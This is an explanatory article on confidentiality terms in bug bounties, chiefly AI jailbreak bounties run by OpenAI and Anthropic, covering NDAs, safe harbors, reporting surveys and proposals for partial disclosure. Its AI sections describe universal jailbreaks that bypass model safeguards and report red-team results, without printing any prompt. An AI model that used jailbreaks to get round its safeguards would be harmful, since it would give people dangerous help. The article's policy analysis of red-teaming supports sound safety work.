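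How these rules apply to bounties is debatable. Bounty terms may impose the same duties as an NDA, but researchers usually accept them as standard text on a website, with no real chance to negotiate. A court would probably enforce a separate NDA that a researcher signed before joining a private program. A confidentiality clause in a public program's policy looks easier to challenge, especially if the researcher found the flaw before accepting the terms and the company offered no other way to report it.

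The wording of particular contracts may also help researchers. PayPal's later terms call all bounty payments "gratuitous" and never oblige it to pay. A researcher who received nothing could argue that PayPal gave nothing in exchange for their silence, although PayPal could reply that it gave permission to test its systems. Under HackerOne's general terms, information is not confidential if the recipient already had it. Researchers know about a flaw before they report it, so they could argue that this exclusion covers their own findings. HackerOne would reply that its definition of confidential information expressly includes the content of reports.

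The First Amendment probably helps researchers less. Crocker told CSO that the Electronic Frontier Foundation strongly believes researchers have a First Amendment right to report their findings. But the amendment restricts the government, and people can generally agree with a private company to keep something confidential.

Even an enforceable NDA may not be worth suing over. Damages depend on the value of the contract unless it specifies an amount, and Park and Albert expect them to be small for minor breaches of website or license terms. They say companies more often close the researcher's account, because lawsuits are expensive and can damage a company's reputation. Occasionally a company may sue at a loss to discourage others or to prevent an embarrassing story.

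Platform terms differ on how much a program owner could claim from a researcher. binreaper quotes an Intigriti clause that makes researchers liable for "any damages" attributable to a breach of confidentiality. HackerOne's general terms exclude claims for lost profits and goodwill, which would probably be the largest losses after bad publicity. A program owner could argue that this limit does not apply to its separate contract with the researcher.

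Neither CSO's report nor the contract-law chapter of Park and Albert's guide cites a court ruling on a bounty NDA. According to the guide, few US court cases have dealt with security research. Researchers therefore have to predict how a court would rule from general contract law, and many will stay silent rather than pay a lawyer to find out if they are right.

### Moussouris's allegation about single-member programs

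In 2021 Katie Moussouris accused companies of getting researchers to sign NDAs by deception. According to TechTarget's *Hackers vs. lawyers*, she said some companies invited a researcher into a private program "when there is nobody in the program but them." The researcher would think they were competing with others to report a flaw that only they had found. Once the researcher signed the NDA, the company could sit on the report and leave them out of any decision about publication. Moussouris said this was more common when companies hired a bounty platform.

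TechTarget's article names no company or researcher involved, and Moussouris's consultancy competes with the platforms for some business. In the same article, Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd does not answer the allegation directly, but says many companies don't make clear whether they want a private, single-user program or a broad public bounty. His remark suggests that single-user programs exist, but not that anyone uses them to deceive researchers. A company might start with one person for an innocent reason, such as testing its process.

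Confidentiality rules would make such a deception hard to detect, because a researcher who may not reveal that a program exists cannot ask others whether they have joined. Someone who discovered the deception might have a good legal argument, since courts can generally cancel a contract that one side obtained through an important false statement. They would still have to show that the company misled them about the other members, and an invitation might not mention other members at all.

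## Confidentiality in bounties for AI safety flaws

AI companies also pay outside researchers to find safety flaws, or ways to make a model behave harmfully. The main target is a universal jailbreak, an input or method that reliably bypasses a model's safeguards for many harmful requests. A published jailbreak could help someone misuse the model, so these companies have a stronger reason for secrecy than Zoom or PayPal had. But their terms also cover information that would do little to help an attacker.

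### OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks, to answer ten questions on biological and chemical risks. OpenAI selected the participants and put all "prompts, completions [the model's answers], findings, and communications" under an NDA. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* used the same NDA wording for a five-question test of a newer model.

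In July 2026, OpenAI turned the biology bounty into an ongoing private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Participants still have to sign an NDA. None of the three announcements gives an end date for the duty of confidentiality.

In March 2026, OpenAI also launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on Bugcrowd (OpenAI, 2026). It covers problems such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, but excludes jailbreaks, which are left to the private programs. The launch announcement gives no publication terms, and OpenAI's general disclosure page refers researchers to the bounty program's rules. If those rules don't address publication either, Bugcrowd's non-disclosure default applies.

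Anthropic's terms depend on the kind of flaw. Flaws in its software and infrastructure fall under a public program on HackerOne. In the program's May 2026 policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks "only" that they coordinate the timing. But it also tells them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until they have its written confirmation. The policy sets no deadline for this confirmation and probably overrides HackerOne's 180-day clause, so a researcher who never receives confirmation may have to stay silent indefinitely.

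Anthropic gives researchers more freedom to warn other companies. It promises never to restrict them from reporting similar flaws in other organizations' services, and it asks them in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) to send a separate report to each affected company.

The HackerOne policy excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. It is unclear whether the policy's disclosure rules or safe harbor apply to those emails. Anthropic pays for jailbreaks through separate, invitation-only programs run with HackerOne. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 in 2024, and Anthropic (2025) raised this to $25,000 the following May. Neither announcement includes confidentiality terms. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, quote a clause that bars participants from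 disclosing any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones," without Anthropic's express consent. FINRA's policy for ordinary software flaws has almost the same wording, so the clause may come from a standard template not written for jailbreaks.

Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. Both have reported jailbreaks to AI companies and would benefit from looser terms. They also describe a much more open Anthropic program, which accepts jailbreaks that make its Claude Fable 5 model assist with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

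| Program | Accepts jailbreaks | Pays | Researcher may publish | Researcher may tell other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI biology bounty | Yes | Up to $50,000 | No, under NDA | Unclear |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | No | Yes | Not stated in announcement | Not stated in announcement |
| Anthropic invitation-only bounty | Yes | Up to $25,000 in May 2025 | Only with consent | Unclear |
| Anthropic public HackerOne program | No | Yes | After written confirmation | Yes, about similar flaws |
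| Anthropic cyber jailbreak program | Yes | No | After agreeing the timing | Yes |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure made Anthropic more open about cyber jailbreaks than about those involving biological or chemical weapons. The US government had shut down access to Fable 5 within days of its launch, reportedly over a cyber jailbreak, and Anthropic needed to show that it could handle reports credibly. This explanation is plausible, but a company could also reasonably be more cautious about weapons that might kill very large numbers of people. Either way, Anthropic has found that it can accept reports of some jailbreaks without an NDA.

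Anthropic itself has also published a fair amount about jailbreaks. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests of a system that filters what users ask Claude and what it answers. In the 2024 bounty, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find one jailbreak that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions, and none succeeded. In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people tried an updated version with eight questions. Four participants or teams got through all eight, one with what Anthropic judged a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid $55,000, named the winners, and listed the general types of technique that worked best.

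Anthropic could report that its safeguards had failed, and roughly how badly, without publishing a working jailbreak. The demonstration was a temporary test, so the company had less at stake than it would with a live product. Anthropic also decided what to publish, which is different from letting a participant publish something the company would rather keep private.

### Two surveys of reporting channels

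*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public reporting channel. Only 48 companies mentioned AI-related flaws. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those accepted them as eligible reports. Most of the companies have not agreed to accept jailbreak reports, so researchers who find jailbreaks in their products have no publication terms to dispute.

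In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that nine allow public disclosure, including Anthropic's HackerOne form and OpenAI's Bugcrowd form. This is less encouraging than it looks because six of the nine belong to coordination bodies, incident databases and similar organizations, several of which exist largely to make flaws public. Anthropic's form also excludes jailbreaks.

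Neither study measures how common NDAs are in private, invitation-only programs, where the strictest known terms apply. Piao and colleagues found ten companies with private programs but could not see their scope, and Longpre and colleagues studied published forms and proposals.

### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

Testing a model for harmful answers can break the developer's usage rules even if the tester means well. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that program owners can adopt. Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, an adopter treats good-faith research on its own AI systems as authorized. It agrees not to sue the researcher or report them to the authorities, and waives terms of service that would interfere with the research. If someone else sues the researcher, the adopter will say, if asked,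 that the research was in good faith.

The statement covers research reported to the program and does not mention publication. A researcher might argue that publishing a warning meets the definition of good-faith research because it helps protect the system's users. But the waiver applies to terms of service and acceptable use policies, so it would not release anyone from an NDA they had signed. Anthropic's own safe harbor for software flaws goes further in one respect by expressly protecting "responsible disclosure" as well as research, but Anthropic decides at its sole discretion who qualifies. HackerOne advises owners not to judge good faith unilaterally or withdraw protection retroactively.

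It is unclear who has adopted the AI safe harbor. New programs get HackerOne's older safe harbor automatically, but owners have to switch on the AI version, which adds a badge to the program's page. HackerOne's announcement and help page name no adopters. The announcement lists Anthropic as a customer, but the AI safe harbor field is blank in the May 2026 record of Anthropic's program policy. The blank field does not show that Anthropic refused. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally control outside research more tightly. Neither company responded to CyberScoop's questions.

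### How far the comparison with software holds

Even critics of the current NDAs accept part of the case for secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that publishing a powerful jailbreak before a fix could let people extract dangerous information, and that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. Publishing a software flaw before it is patched carries a similar risk. But a jailbreak can also produce answers that remain dangerous after the developer blocks it, such as usable instructions for a weapon. The nearest equivalent in software is customer data exposed by a flaw, which a researcher should not publish after the fix either.

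Some companies also doubt that they can fix jailbreaks. According to Piao and colleagues, Google says it excludes them partly because fully mitigating the problem "may be completely infeasible," and OpenAI says some AI flaws "cannot be fixed directly." If a flaw is never fixed, researchers can never publish under a rule that makes them wait for a fix. Letting them publish after 90 days regardless could make a dangerous method public while it still works.

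Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's related claim that fixing such problems takes long-term effort across several disciplines. They point to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Both sides may be right, because a developer can block a particular jailbreak without making its model safe from all others. Publication should depend on whether the reported jailbreak still works, which a developer can test. Developers can also update a model on their own servers for everyone at once, but they can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

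The harm from publishing one more jailbreak depends on the model. Research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Keeping one of these jailbreaks secret protects little if attackers can easily find another. Working jailbreaks are scarcer for a model that resists such attempts, so keeping the method secret protects more.

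A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's. This is a reason to keep the method from the public until every affected developer has had time to respond, but also a strong reason to tell those developers. Longpre and colleagues found that organizations receiving reports do not share them by default, so the researcher has to contact each developer separately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it isn't clear whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty NDAs allow this. OpenAI's terms, read literally, would forbid it because they cover the prompts and the findings. The NDA could then leave another company's users exposed to a method that OpenAI already knows about. In software, CERT/CC can notify several vendors about a shared flaw and coordinate when they all publish.

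Critics also argue that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking companies' safety claims. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers grade jailbreak reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have an incentive to understate the results because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. They add that fear of lawsuits may discourage a company from acknowledging a report, because a written record could later help someone prove negligence. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak. The email included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and the only response was automated. No NDA was involved, so the episode is evidence of poor handling of reports rather than of harm from NDAs, but under an NDA the researcher could not have told anyone about it.

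The lack of a deadline makes this worse. Zoom users could hope that Leitschuh would publish after 90 days, but people who rely on a developer's safeguards against biological misuse have no comparable assurance, because a participant in the private bounty may have to keep quiet even if the developer does nothing. Researchers who reject these terms can post their jailbreaks on social media, and many do, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave as well as Longpre and colleagues. An NDA that drives skilled people away may therefore lead to more careless publication.

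### Publishing part of a flaw and warning other developers

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower NDA. It would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers could notify governments at any time, as well as other developers whose models have the same flaw.

This would separate the four things that OpenAI's terms treat alike. Dangerous completions should stay secret permanently, and prompts should stay secret at least while they still work on any developer's model. Disclosing that a model had a universal jailbreak, with its date and severity, would help an attacker much less. Communications with the developer could show whether the company responded, and often wouldn't help an attacker at all if the researcher removed technical details.

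Partial disclosure also has drawbacks. Attackers who learn that a model has a jailbreak know it's worth looking for one, and readers can't easily verify the claim. If a researcher calls a jailbreak severe and the company calls it trivial, nobody else can tell who is right without seeing the method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would collect reports, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected developer and later help the researcher publish. This would solve the verification problem, but the clearinghouse would hold a collection of working jailbreaks and would need very good security.

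Anthropic has already published a scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Researchers can use the FLARE-AI tool to prepare one flaw report and send it to several developers and coordinators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with an agreement to share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

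The UK government's cybersecurity and AI security agencies have been more tentative. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they welcomed OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties in 2025 but left open how public such programs should be and how companies should handle attacks that work on more than one model.

A recent change to Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how confidentiality can get in the way of warning others. The project, which is not a bounty program, gives selected organizations, including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, access to the Claude Mythos Preview model to find software vulnerabilities. Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reported on May 18 that Anthropic was relaxing its earlier position so that partners could warn others who might have similar vulnerabilities.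 According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, partners may now share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press. They are still supposed to follow the usual norms of responsible disclosure.

Anthropic said there had never been a specific Glasswing NDA. Partners had asked for confidentiality protections at the outset, and their agreements included them, a spokesperson said in teiss' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*. Anthropic's reason for letting partners share findings, quoted in Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*, was that sharing key information broadly would have "maximum defensive impact." Critics of jailbreak NDAs make a similar argument. Glasswing deals with software vulnerabilities, which are easier to patch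 than jailbreaks, so its new terms would not transfer directly to jailbreak bounties. The partners were also large organizations that could ask Anthropic for the terms they wanted, while a researcher applying to OpenAI's biology bounty has to sign the NDA to take part.
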